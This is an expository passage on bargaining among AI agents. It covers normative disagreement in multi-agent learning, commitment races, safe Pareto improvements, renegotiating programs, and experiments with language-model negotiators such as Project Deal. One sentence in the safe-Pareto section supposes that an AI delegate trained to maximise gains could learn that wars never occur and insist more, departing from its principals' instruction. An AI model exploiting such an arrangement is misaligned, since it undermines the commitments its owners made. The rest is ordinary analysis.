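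This disagreement would be easier to avoid if the payoffs were 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky. The game would then look the same from both sides, and any rule that treats the parties alike would accept the coin toss. Stastny and colleagues therefore concentrate on asymmetric games. However, the asymmetry in the table depends on comparing Ada's utility with Ben's. If we double Ben's payoffs, which changes none of his choices, the payoffs become 4 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 4 for Stravinsky. The total no longer favours either concert, and the coin toss gives both parties 3. The disagreement therefore arises only if someone treats the two parties' payoffs as comparable in size, which a system trained to maximise a sum of rewards does automatically.

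### What happened when the agents met

Stastny and colleagues trained agents on four games.

| Game | What the agents do | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate or defect in each round | Social dilemma |
| Coin Game | Collect red and blue coins on a grid. Any coin earns 1, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2 | Social dilemma |
| Repeated Bach or Stravinsky | Choose a concert in each round, with the payoffs above | Bargaining problem |
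| Bargaining Coin Game | Collect "cooperation" coins, which need both agents at once and benefit one of them more, or "disagreement" coins, which an agent of the right colour can take alone | Both |

The first of the two learning methods is learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), in which an agent adjusts its behaviour while accounting for how the change will affect what the other agent learns next. The agent is given no standard of fairness.

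The second method, a form of tit-for-tat, does need such a standard. The researchers choose a welfare function, a formula that scores each pair of payoffs. The agent learns one policy that maximises this score and another that minimises the other agent's reward. It follows the first policy until it detects a defection, then uses the second to punish the other agent for a while. Some agents used the total reward as their welfare function, and others used the total minus a penalty for inequality.

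The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs. To avoid favoring either welfare function, they scored each pair by the one that gave its outcome the higher score. A pair scores 1 if its outcome is the best possible under either function, and 0 if cooperation fails completely.

In the two social dilemmas, the separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when both agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. Even though nobody had given them conflicting standards, LOLA agents from different training runs often failed to meet in the repeated concert game because their runs had settled on different concerts.

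In the bargaining Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents also mistook attempts at fairness for defection. An agent that maximises the total expects both agents to collect only cooperation coins. If the other agent gets less from these coins, it may occasionally take a disagreement coin to reduce the inequality. The first agent treats this as a defection and punishes it.

### Agents with more than one standard

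Stastny and colleagues next gave some agents a set of welfare functions instead of one. Such an agent starts with one function and picks again at random from its set if the other agent seems to be following a different standard. It punishes only what it still regards as defection. The researchers call this policy norm-adaptive. The table shows the scores in the bargaining Coin Game, where "equality" means the total minus the penalty for inequality.

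| First agent's standard | Second agent: total | Second agent: equality | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the first agent maximised the total and the second cared about equality, they scored 0.12. Making the second agent adaptive raised the score to 0.69, and making the first adaptive raised it to 0.91.

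The opposite pairing scored 0.92 without any adaptive agent. The two roles differ because cooperation coins benefit one agent more than the other, so this pairing may have given each agent a standard that favoured the other. One agent would then have tolerated a loss of coins that the other didn't try to take. If this explanation is right, different standards cause most of their harm when each agent's standard favours that agent. People who choose a standard for their own agent may well choose one that favours it.

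In the repeated concert game, adaptive agents failed to coordinate only when their sets of welfare functions had none in common. Agents with larger sets take longer to find a match. If both choose at random from the same ten welfare functions, they match one time in ten. Stastny and colleagues suggest that an agent should favor the welfare functions that the other is likely to hold.

### The price of flexibility

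A flexible agent reaches more agreements, but often on the other agent's terms. Suppose each agent in the concert game can insist on its own standard or be flexible. If we ignore the rounds they lose while searching, and assume that two flexible agents go to each concert half the time, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Ben's agent insists on Stravinsky | Ben's agent is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's agent insists on Bach | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
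| Ada's agent is flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If Ben's agent insists, Ada gets 2 with a flexible agent and nothing with an insistent one. If his agent is flexible, she gets 3 with a flexible agent and 4 with an insistent one. She should choose an insistent agent if she thinks the chance of his being flexible is above 2/3, and the same threshold applies to Ben. If both are too optimistic, they both choose insistent agents and get nothing.

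Stastny and colleagues argue that better algorithms can't remove this trade-off. Suppose two agents that both follow the equality standard are in equilibrium, and Ada's agent gets 2. If it could get more by insisting on Bach while Ben's agent kept the same policy, it would have a reason to switch, and the two policies would not be in equilibrium. So when Ada's agent insists on Bach and Ben's insists on Stravinsky, she gets at most 2. By the same reasoning, he gets at most 1. A coin toss would give them 3 and 1.5, but an agent can only reach results like that against an insistent opponent by rewarding insistence, which lets others exploit it.

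This is early work on small games. Each agent knew the other's rewards exactly, and the researchers wrote the list of standards by hand. They also discarded some training runs, such as those in the concert game where agents trained to maximise the total reward learned the equal outcome instead. The results show that normative disagreement can destroy most of the gains from cooperation, but not how often it would arise between systems that people use.

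The incompatible demands in Erdogan and colleagues' auctions suggest that more capable systems can have a related problem, even when nobody has trained them to follow different standards. Several later theoretical papers are about commitments agents could make before they meet, so that such disagreements do less damage.

### Commitment races

Insisting works well against a flexible opponent, so each side has a reason to fix its demand before the other does. This is called a commitment race, and both sides lose if they fix incompatible demands.

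Suppose Ada and Ben have 100 units to split, and each can either commit to demanding 70 or stay open. If neither commits, they split the units equally. If one commits, the other accepts the remaining 30, and if both commit, they get nothing. Ada thinks there is a one-in-three chance that Ben has committed. She then expects 2/3 × 70 = 46.7 units if she commits and 1/3 × 30 + 2/3 × 50 = 43.3 if she stays open, so she commits. If Ben reasons the same way, both get nothing. This can happen whenever each thinks the chance that the other has committed is below 40%.

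The race to commit also encourages agents to act hastily. If Ada checks whether Ben has committed before making her own decision, she will give in if he has. This gives Ben a reason to commit before she checks. Ada may therefore do better by committing first, before she has learned anything about Ben or thought carefully about what to demand, even though we would ordinarily expect more information and thought to improve a negotiator's decisions.

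Software agents may be able to prove their commitments by letting others read their code, which makes a commitment more useful and so more tempting. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two people each submit a program to arrange a meeting. The programs can read each other's code before choosing one of three meeting times. The first is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the programs choose different times, there is no meeting and both get 0.

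Suppose each person expects the other to submit a program that usually chooses its owner's favourite time, but switches to the other time when facing a program that always chooses it. The best reply is a program that always chooses one's own favourite. If both people submit such a program, they never meet. Reading each other's code doesn't help, because neither program contains an instruction to switch.

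### Sometimes refusing an unfair offer

Ada could commit to a standard of fairness instead of a demand, and accept unfair offers just rarely enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose she thinks a fair deal would give her and Ben $10 each, and he makes a final offer of $15 for himself and $4 for her. If she accepts with a probability just below 10/15, or 2/3, he expects just under $10, so he gains nothing over offering the fair deal.

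If Ben makes the offer anyway, Ada expects about $2.67, compared with $4 if she always accepted. Her rule is worthwhile only if it is likely to change what people offer her, so they have to know about it, perhaps from her reputation or her code. With a stranger who can't predict her behaviour and will never meet her again, she loses about $1.33 on average and gains nothing in return.

Now suppose Ada and Ben have 100 units to split, and Ben isn't trying to exploit her. Ada sincerely believes 50 each is fair, and Ben sincerely believes he deserves more. He makes a final offer based on his own standard, and she applies her rule.

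| What Ben thinks he deserves | Chance that Ada accepts | Ben expects | Ada expects | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 98% | 50 | 48.0 | 2.0 |
| 55 | 91% | 50 | 40.9 | 9.1 |
| 60 | 83% | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 75 | 67% | 50 | 16.7 | 33.3 |

Small disagreements cause only small losses. This is a large advantage over fixed demands, since demands of 51 and 50 would always fail. But compared with an equal split, Ada bears the whole loss, because the rule removes only what Ben would have gained from his offer.

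They can do better if they know each other's standards and can agree on a lottery. If Ben thinks a 60–40 split in his favor is fair, they can arrange for each to get, on average, what the other considers fair for them, which is 40 for Ada and 50 for Ben. For example, they could give Ada 44.4 units and Ben 55.6 with a probability of 90%, and otherwise not trade. The expected loss falls from 16.7 to 10. Ben also gains nothing by exaggerating. If he claimed to deserve 70, Ada would expect only 30, but he would still expect 50.

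If Ada's refusals can change Ben's offers, she could try to get more than a fair share by claiming that she deserves 80 and refusing offers accordingly. This would work if Ben simply adapts to her rule. But if he reasons as she does, he will also claim 80, and the lottery will then give them only 20 each. Ada therefore has a reason to choose a standard that Ben would probably choose too, though this argument is weak if he doesn't reason as she does.

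Some critics object that committing to a fair split is just an attempt to win a commitment race, not a way to prevent one. This seems right, but the race does much less damage if both sides commit to moderate standards and sometimes accept less. The rule requires their views of fairness to be close, but not identical.

### Knowing what the offer is worth to the other side

To calculate the right probability, Ada has to know how much Ben gains from his offer. If he convinces her that $5 of his $15 will go on costs, the offer seems to give him only $10, and she accepts it for certain. The rule therefore gives Ben a reason to understate his gains.

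His attitude to risk also matters. If his utility is the square root of his money, Ada can remove his gain by accepting the unfair offer with probability √10/√15, or about 0.82. If she accepts with probability 2/3, she refuses more often than she needs to. But if she uses 0.82 and his utility is proportional to money, he expects $12.25 from the unfair offer. With the fair amount fixed at $10, he would therefore like to seem averse to risk, whereas under the Nash rule he would like to seem indifferent to it.

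Ada can allow for her uncertainty by refusing more often, but then she will lose more deals with honest people. Allan Gibbard showed in the 1970s that if the parties could have any preferences, a procedure that gives nobody a reason to lie must be a lottery over restrictive rules. Each of these rules either gives only one party any influence or allows only two outcomes. The mediator's fixed price of 0.5 for a buyer and a seller allowed only two outcomes. The refusal rule is more flexible than any of these, so it can't be completely safe from lies.

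### Replacing the worst outcome

Ada and Ben can also reduce the harm from their disagreement without resolving it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) developed this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A safe Pareto improvement is a change that leaves every party at least as well off as it would have been without the change, no matter how the original game would have gone.

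For example, suppose Ada and Ben each send a delegate to negotiate over a territory worth 100. If both delegates insist, the two sides fight a war that each is equally likely to win and that costs each side 30.

| | Ben's delegate insists | Ben's delegate yields |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's delegate insists | 20, 20 | 70, 30 |
| Ada's delegate yields | 30, 70 | 50, 50 |

Ada and Ben agree in advance to toss a coin for the territory whenever there would have been a war. Each then expects 50 instead of 20. But if the delegates take this agreement into account, both will always insist, because insisting now gives the better result whatever the other does. If Ben's delegate would have yielded without the agreement, Ada gets 50 instead of 70.

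To make the change safe, Ada and Ben tell their delegates to choose exactly as they would if insisting could still lead to war. Whenever both delegates insist, Ada and Ben each gain 30, and otherwise nothing changes. Ada and Ben can do this without predicting how often the delegates will insist or agreeing on who would have got the better deal, but they have to trust the delegates to follow the instruction. An AI delegate that has learned to get as much as possible might discover that wars never happen and start to insist more often.

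We can apply the same reasoning when the parties play the game themselves. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who has to choose which of two games Alice and Bob will play, without knowing which equilibrium they will reach in either. If the second game is the same as the first except that every outcome gives both players 10 more, we can expect Alice and Bob to play both games the same way, so the second is better for both.

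Other papers look at the promises this requires. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) considers commitments that the parties can verify afterwards. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), the players first play a "token game", in which moves are only words, and commit to real actions that depend on its result. The token game must keep the original game's structure but give better payoffs. This is easier if the players can also commit to destroy some utility, transfer it to each other, or exchange it with an outsider such as an insurer. In the paper's experiments, these additional commitments did substantially better than earlier methods.

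Parties may still disagree about which improvement to use, and Oesterheld and Conitzer recognise that this can recreate the original bargaining problem. For example, a lottery that gave Ada a 60% chance of the territory would also be better than war for both sides, as would one that gave her a 40% chance.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem for programs that can read each other's code. Each program contains a default plan and a procedure for renegotiating. Each program first works out what would happen if both followed their defaults. If that outcome is inefficient and both accept the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. In the meeting example, the default plans choose different times, but the programs could renegotiate to the third time, which gives each person 1 instead of 0.

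If each program proposes a single improvement, the proposals may differ. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of outcomes it would accept. If the two sets overlap, a selection rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Both programs must use the same selection rule, but the parties have no reason to disagree about which one, because each can adjust its set to get the same result under a different rule.

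Each party's important decision is what to put in its set. In the territory game, the worst efficient outcome for either party gives it 30. Suppose both programs insist on 70, so the default result is war, but the parties can also choose to waste some of the territory's value. Ada's program adds every outcome in which Ben gets exactly 30 and she gets between 30 and 70. Ben's program adds every outcome in which Ada gets exactly 30 and he gets between 30 and 70. The only outcome in both sets is 30 for each, so they get that. They waste 40 units, but each is still 10 better off than in a war.

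If Ada added an equal split, Ben might refuse a deal that gave her 70 and that he would otherwise have accepted, so she leaves it out. Ben never gets more than 30 in the outcomes she adds, so he gains nothing by steering her away from a deal that is better for her. Her program also checks Ben's program before adding anything. Otherwise, the selection rule might pick 30 each when Ben would have accepted something better for her.

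DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each party weakly prefers to extend its set in this way, whatever program it would otherwise have used. If both do, each gets at least as much as in the efficient outcome it likes least. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this pair of minimum payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. The lottery between two standards of fairness is similar, since 40 was the lower of the two shares the standards gave Ada, and 50 was the lower of the two they gave Ben. The renegotiation programs instead use each party's lowest share in any efficient outcome, which usually guarantees less but doesn't require the parties to have any standard of fairness.

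The guarantee's value depends on how bad the conflict would be. If Ada and Ben could divide the territory in any way, the worst efficient outcome for each would be to surrender all of it and get 0. A war worth 20 to each would be better than that, so the guarantee wouldn't prevent it. If war were worth −50 to each, the guarantee would raise both payoffs to 0. These programs are therefore most useful for avoiding disasters that are worse for everyone than complete surrender, such as a nuclear war.

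DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this. If Ada is confident enough that Ben will accept 30, she has no reason to accept less than 70, and he may be just as confident about her. The guarantee holds despite such mistaken beliefs but doesn't correct them.

### How plausible are the assumptions?

The proof assumes that the parties submit their programs at the same time, know each other's payoffs and can make binding commitments. It also assumes that a party choosing between two programs with the same average payoff prefers the one that is more willing to renegotiate.

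The most doubtful assumption is that neither party expects the other to punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If Ada adds outcomes to her set, she must be certain that Ben's program won't respond by removing outcomes that are good for her. DiGiovanni and colleagues argued that Ben would have no reason to do this, because none of the outcomes she adds makes him better off at her expense.

Lukas Finnveden pointed out a problem with this argument. If Ada's program always adds these outcomes, Ben may have a reason to accept fewer of the others. For example, he might have accepted 30 to avoid a war worth 20 to him. Once her program protects him from the war, he can refuse her demand for 70 and still get 30, so he loses nothing by refusing. He might then hold out for something better, and she could lose a deal worth 70 to her.

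Ada's program might solve this by adding the outcomes only if Ben's program doesn't take advantage of them in this way. This seems promising, but nobody appears to have proved that it works. A July 2026 note to readers softened the original claims about how plausible the assumptions are. For now, we should probably treat the guarantee as a proof that such programs are possible under favourable conditions, not as a prediction that self-interested agents would adopt them.

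It's also unclear how to build such programs from current AI systems. Reading the code of a neural network doesn't generally reveal which deals it will accept. Developers could perhaps put the renegotiation procedure in a small, separate program that both sides can inspect and that determines their agents' final actions. They would still have to deal with private information, since DiGiovanni and colleagues leave to future work the case where the parties don't know each other's payoffs.

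## Language models as negotiators: situation and skill

An AI agent that gets a good deal for its owner may have bargained well, or it may only have held the stronger position. As with Ada and Ben, we can separate skill from position by having the negotiators switch places. This is easier with AI agents than with people, because researchers can rerun the negotiation from scratch with the roles exchanged.

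An agent may also fail to use a strong position. It may not realise that it is strong enough to refuse an offer, or it may realise this and still settle for too little. We therefore need to know how far agents use the positions they have, and how much their results differ when their positions are the same.

### Leverage described in words

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models bargain over the price of a house, with the same model playing both buyer and seller in each negotiation. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000, which left $10,000 to divide.

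They then described one side as strong or weak. The strong seller had a house in high demand and no reason to hurry, while the weak seller wanted to get rid of the house in a recession. The strong buyer was looking for an investment and had several similar houses to choose from. The weak buyer had young children, needed to move soon and had found nothing else. The descriptions therefore varied alternatives and time pressure together. The table shows median prices in thousands of dollars when the models were also given the details of the house and the sale prices of similar houses.

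| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

Theory predicts that sellers in a strong position get a higher price than sellers in a weak one, and that buyers in a strong position pay less. Only GPT-4.1-mini's buyers fit this prediction. The o4-mini sellers got $8,700 more when weak than when strong. When the models knew nothing about the house, the price moved in the predicted direction in one of the eight comparisons, moved in the opposite direction in another, and did not change in the other six.

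This is good evidence that these models didn't turn a description of strength into a better deal, but the test was hard. In the instructions that Shah and colleagues reproduce, the price limits are the same for strong and weak parties. The strong buyer knew that other houses existed but not exactly how much it would gain by choosing one, so theory predicts the direction of the price change but not its size. The instructions also gave the buyer a target of $225,000, which was also the lowest price the seller would accept. A buyer that insists on that price will often get it, however strong either party is.

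People did better than the models at settling midway between the limits. In an earlier experiment with the same house and limits, their median price was the midpoint, $230,000, while the four models' medians ranged from $225,000 to $228,500. But those people bargained only in the neutral version, without strong or weak parties, so we can't tell whether they would have used an advantage better than the models did. The experiments on outside options suggest they would have used it, though less than theory predicts.

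Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models don't negotiate better. They tested only four small models from one company, which is too narrow a sample to establish this, and all four are now more than a year old.

### Patience stated in numbers

Models respond much more to their position when it is a number in their payoffs. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations between a manufacturer and a retailer. The manufacturer makes a product for $30 a unit, and the retailer sells it for $60. They take turns offering a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't agree.

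Only the retailer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. Actual demand varies around that average with a standard deviation of 10. Each unsold unit or missed sale costs $30, so the best order equals average demand. That order creates an expected gain of about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low, and the payment determines how the two sides share this gain.

Both agents knew how much each would lose by waiting. In the most unequal cases, one side's payoff shrank by 10% each round and the other's by 60%, equivalent to δ values of 0.9 and 0.4 in Rubinstein's model. Liang and Xu compared the results with a Bayesian equilibrium, in which the manufacturer uses Bayes' rule to revise its beliefs about demand after each of the retailer's moves, and both sides respond as well as they can. The table shows the retailer's share of the gain when each model bargained with a copy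 of itself.

| Retailer's δ | Manufacturer's δ | Share in the Bayesian equilibrium | Language models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |

The more patient side did better in both cases, as theory predicts. But swapping the two sides' levels of patience moved the split by only 31 percentage points, compared with 78 in equilibrium. All nine models divided the gain more equally than purely selfish players would, as people also tend to do.

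A more equal split can still leave the impatient side worse off, because the models took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. If a retailer's payoff shrinks by 60% a round, a deal in the third round is worth 16% of what it would be worth in the first. The retailer would do better to accept 13% of the gain in the first round than 40% in the third, which is equivalent to 6.4% in the first.

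In Liang and Xu's calculation, four factors (patience, the level of demand, who made the first offer and how advanced the model was) together explain only about 15% of the variation in how the models divided the gain. Patience accounts for 90% of that explained variation. The calculation did not include the company that made the model, which turned out to matter a great deal.

The models in this study may have responded to their bargaining positions because they had exact numbers and a formula for their payoffs, or because most of them were more capable than the models that bargained over the house. The two studies differ in both respects. The final-offer experiments by Erdogan and colleagues also support the view that models use an advantage when the rules make it clear.

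### Choosing how patient to seem

An agent is as patient as its instructions make it, and its owner can choose a value of δ that doesn't match how much the owner loses from delay. Both agents in these negotiations treated the stated values as facts. In theory, an owner should then claim to be very patient, because the other side will concede more.

This mostly worked for manufacturers. When a manufacturer's true δ was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average if the instructions gave it as 0.9. Retailers were less predictable. When their true δ was 0.9, five of the nine models did better if the instructions gave a lower value. GPT-5-mini earned $234 more on average when the stated value was 0.7, a gain of about 15% of the average amount to be divided. One possible reason is that an agent told that waiting loses it little will turn down offers it should accept.

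These gains are probably somewhat exaggerated, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, with only 15 negotiations per setting in each situation. Outside the laboratory, the other side would also have good reason to doubt a stated value of δ. Still, the experiment shows that an owner shouldn't assume an agent will use more patience well just because a rational negotiator would.

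### Models that favour one side of the table

When two copies of the same model bargain with equal patience, neither has an advantage in position or general skill. Over the whole experiment, the differences in patience somewhat favoured the manufacturer. Yet some models consistently gave most of the gain to the retailer, while others gave more to the manufacturer.

| Company | Most advanced model | Middle model | Simplest model |
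|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38% (GPT-5.2) | 42% (GPT-5-mini) | 40% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Google | 54% (Gemini-3-Pro) | 51% (Gemini-3-Flash) | 44% (Gemini-2.5-Flash) |
| Alibaba | 91% (Qwen3-Max) | 67% (Qwen3-32B) | 53% (Qwen2.5-14B) |

The table shows the retailer's average share. Qwen3-Max averaged 91% as the retailer, but its opponent was another copy of Qwen3-Max, which kept only 9%. The 91% alone is therefore not evidence that the model negotiates well. The house sales had a similar pattern. GPT-4.1-nano usually agreed on prices close to the seller's best, while GPT-4o-mini settled at the buyer's best price almost every time.

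Liang and Xu could not identify the cause of these leanings. The differences between companies remained when the agents exchanged only numbers, so persuasive language can't be the whole explanation. The two roles had different instructions, and rewording them might change the exact shares. The comparison between companies is more reliable, because every model had the same instructions for each role.

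### What happens when the models switch places

Pairing different models and then swapping their roles separates skill from a bias towards one role. Liang and Xu did this with the most advanced model from each company and with two OpenAI models. The shares below come from their results, and the last column is the average over both roles.

| Pair | First model's share as retailer | First model's share as manufacturer | Average |
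|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro against GPT-5.2 | 54.3% | 57.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.2 against Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 40.9% | 53.7% |
| Gemini-3-Pro against Qwen3-Max | 79.0% | 38.8% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 64.8% | 58.6% |

As the manufacturer, Gemini-3-Pro got only 38.8% against Qwen3-Max, but it did better than Qwen3-Max, which got 21.0% in the same position. When it bargained with itself, Qwen3-Max was about as good as the other two models at finding efficient deals, so a model that is good at creating value may still be poor at claiming it.

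We can treat these averages as bargaining weights, for example 0.56 for Gemini-3-Pro and 0.44 for GPT-5.2, and test whether the results of two pairs predict the result of the third. Gemini-3-Pro's average share was 11.3 points larger than GPT-5.2's, and GPT-5.2's was 7.3 points larger than Qwen3-Max's. If skill is stable, the two gaps should add up, giving Gemini-3-Pro an advantage of about 18.6 points over Qwen3-Max. The actual advantage was 17.8. The close match may be partly luck, since each difference is uncertain by a few points and this is the only such check, but it is what we would expect if the models differed in skill.

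Position still mattered more than skill. In the negotiations between companies, the retailer got 80.6% when it was the patient side and 46.1% when the manufacturer was, a difference of 34.5 points. Swapping the two models' roles changed the split by 7 to 18 points. On this comparison, position had roughly two to five times as much effect as skill. However, the difference in patience was extreme, since one side lost 60% of its payoff each round and the other only 10%. If both sides lost payoff at about the same rate, skill might well decide who got more.

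The study included no models from Anthropic, and companies have since released newer models. Liang and Xu expect the rankings to change with each new version but think differences between companies will remain. The second prediction is plausible because these differences appeared in both older and newer models.

### The same person with a better agent

In Project Deal, Anthropic changed people's agents while keeping their positions almost the same. It ran the experiment in December 2025 with 69 of its employees in San Francisco. In an interview of less than ten minutes, each employee told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent then had $100 to spend and traded in the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. In the market where employees carried out the deals, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

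Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, represented everyone. In the other two, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, with equal odds. The people, their belongings and their price limits were the same in every market.

Opus users completed about two more deals on average than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Together, these effects add $5.13 to the price when Opus sells to Haiku rather than Haiku to Opus, about a quarter of the average price of $20.05. The same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when represented by Opus and $38 when represented by Haiku.

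Under the Nash solution with equal weights, a seller's price rises by half of any improvement in their fallback, so a seller using Haiku would have needed a fallback worth $5.36 more to gain the same $2.68. In this sense skill is a form of power, and people can buy it even if they have no better offer elsewhere. But most of the price advantage disappears if the other side buys an equally good agent.

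Part of the $2.68 may come from finding better trading partners rather than haggling. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimate covers only the deals the agents made, and that the agents chose whom to deal with. An agent that finds a keener buyer helps its owner by improving the owner's position, not by using the same position more skilfully.

### Who notices a weaker agent?

The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Opus users were slightly more satisfied with their deals, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

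The participants also ranked their results in the four markets without knowing which model had represented them. Among the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. This difference isn't statistically significant, but with only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for it to be, so the test could easily miss a moderate preference.

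Outside an experiment, the disadvantage of a weak agent would be even harder to see. These participants could compare their results in four markets, but someone who sells a bike for $38 normally can't know that another agent would have got $65. People can often see that they have a poor alternative or a pressing deadline, but they are less likely to notice that their agent is weak, and so less likely to complain about it or replace it.

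Aggressive instructions made little difference. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions didn't pay less, and sellers who gave them were not significantly more likely to sell. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about models, because people chose their own instructions, while models were assigned at random.

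The dollar amounts apply only to these two models and to an office where colleagues were selling things they no longer wanted. But in Project Swap, too, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. A gap between expensive and cheap agents will probably persist as both improve, though this experiment doesn't show how large it will be.

### Warm and ruthless instructions

A much larger experiment varied the instructions instead and kept the model the same. In February 2025, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*) held a competition that invited people around the world to write instructions for a negotiating agent. The agents conducted more than 180,000 negotiations, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the results in 2026.

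In the final round, 197 agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a rental contract and a job offer. Each agent met every other one in both roles, so no agent could win by having the better role or weaker opponents. Because every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, differences in their results came from their instructions or from chance.

Vaccaro and colleagues used another language model to score how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. Warm agents reached more deals, and in negotiations with several issues they earned more for themselves and created more value overall. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less and dominant agents claimed more.

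These results are compatible because an agent with no deal earned very little. In the negotiations with several issues, an agent got 500 points without a deal and at most 3,500 with one. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 90% of the time and averages 1,800 points per deal, while a ruthless agent averages 2,200 per deal but reaches one only 60% of the time. The warm agent averages 0.9 × 1,800 + 0.1 × 500 = 1,670 points overall, and the ruthless one averages 0.6 × 2,200 + 0.4 × 500 = 1,520. The ruthless agent would have to reach a deal at least 69% of the time to match the warm one.

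A press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026) describes two of the entries. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it did badly even at claiming value for itself. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, and then to use everything it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It reached agreements easily and did well for itself too.

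These agents gave up profitable deals because the other side was rude, which a purely selfish agent would not do. They behaved much like the people who gave up money to escape an insulting offer when they had the right to quit. The organisers had reminded the agents that they could walk away, which may have made them more willing to leave. Either way, a ruthless agent needs to know how its opponent will respond, because the opponent's payoffs may not be a reliable guide.

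The value of a warm style probably depends on bargaining position. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an interview with Walsh, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, suggests that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a party with very poor alternatives may stay even if treated badly. This is plausible, since a ruthless agent does badly mainly because it drives others away. But the competition didn't make one side's alternatives much better or worse to test this.

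It is also hard to know how much of the effect comes from warmth itself. The participants chose their own styles, and those who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways. The overall ranking also rewarded agents for making a good impression, which favours warmth, although the results for deals and points don't depend on this.

The choice of GPT-4o-mini is a more serious limitation. When Liang and Xu had copies of this model bargain with each other, at least one side accepted a deal with an expected loss in 36% of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse such deals. The most advanced models of the three companies never did this. An agent that struggles to tell whether a deal is profitable may depend more on the conversation's tone than a more capable agent would.

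Instructions mattered a lot in the competition but little in Project Deal. Participants in the competition wrote complete strategies, which they could test and revise, and the organisers told each agent to forget everything it knew about negotiation and follow the advice. In Project Deal, most people gave only a few words of guidance in an interview about their belongings. A preference for hard bargaining may not help much unless it comes with a plan. Anthropic notes that the Project Deal result is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed.

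### Opening offers, concessions and reading the other side

The experiments also suggest that one thing skilled agents do differently is ask for more at the start. In Project Deal, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed for it. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer talked it down to $35. Gemini-3-Pro, the strongest of the three models that Liang and Xu paired with each other, typically claimed 82% to 92% of the gain in its first offer. Qwen3-Max, the weakest of the three, tended as a manufacturer to respond with prices a little above its own cost, which gave away most of the gain before the other side had asked for it.

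Agents also differ in how long they hold out. When GPT-5.2 was the manufacturer and GPT-5-mini the retailer, they took 2.46 rounds to agree and the manufacturer earned $931. When they switched roles, they took 2.03 rounds and the manufacturer earned $680. If a manufacturer's payoff shrinks by 10% a round, the extra wait reduces it by only about 4%, far less than the manufacturer gains by holding out. If the payoff shrank by 60% a round, the wait would reduce it by about a third, which would wipe out the gain. Holding out is therefore a skill only when an agent's position allows it to wait.

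These models had more trouble working out the other side's situation. In the Bayesian equilibrium, a manufacturer that moves first offers a contract that suits a retailer with high demand. A retailer with low demand refuses and makes a counteroffer, which reveals its low demand, and they agree by the second round. When the models played the manufacturer, they instead opened with an average of 60.5 units, about halfway between the best orders for high and low demand. This is a sensible guess, but it isn't designed to find out which kind of retailer they are facing, which helps explain why the talks took so long.

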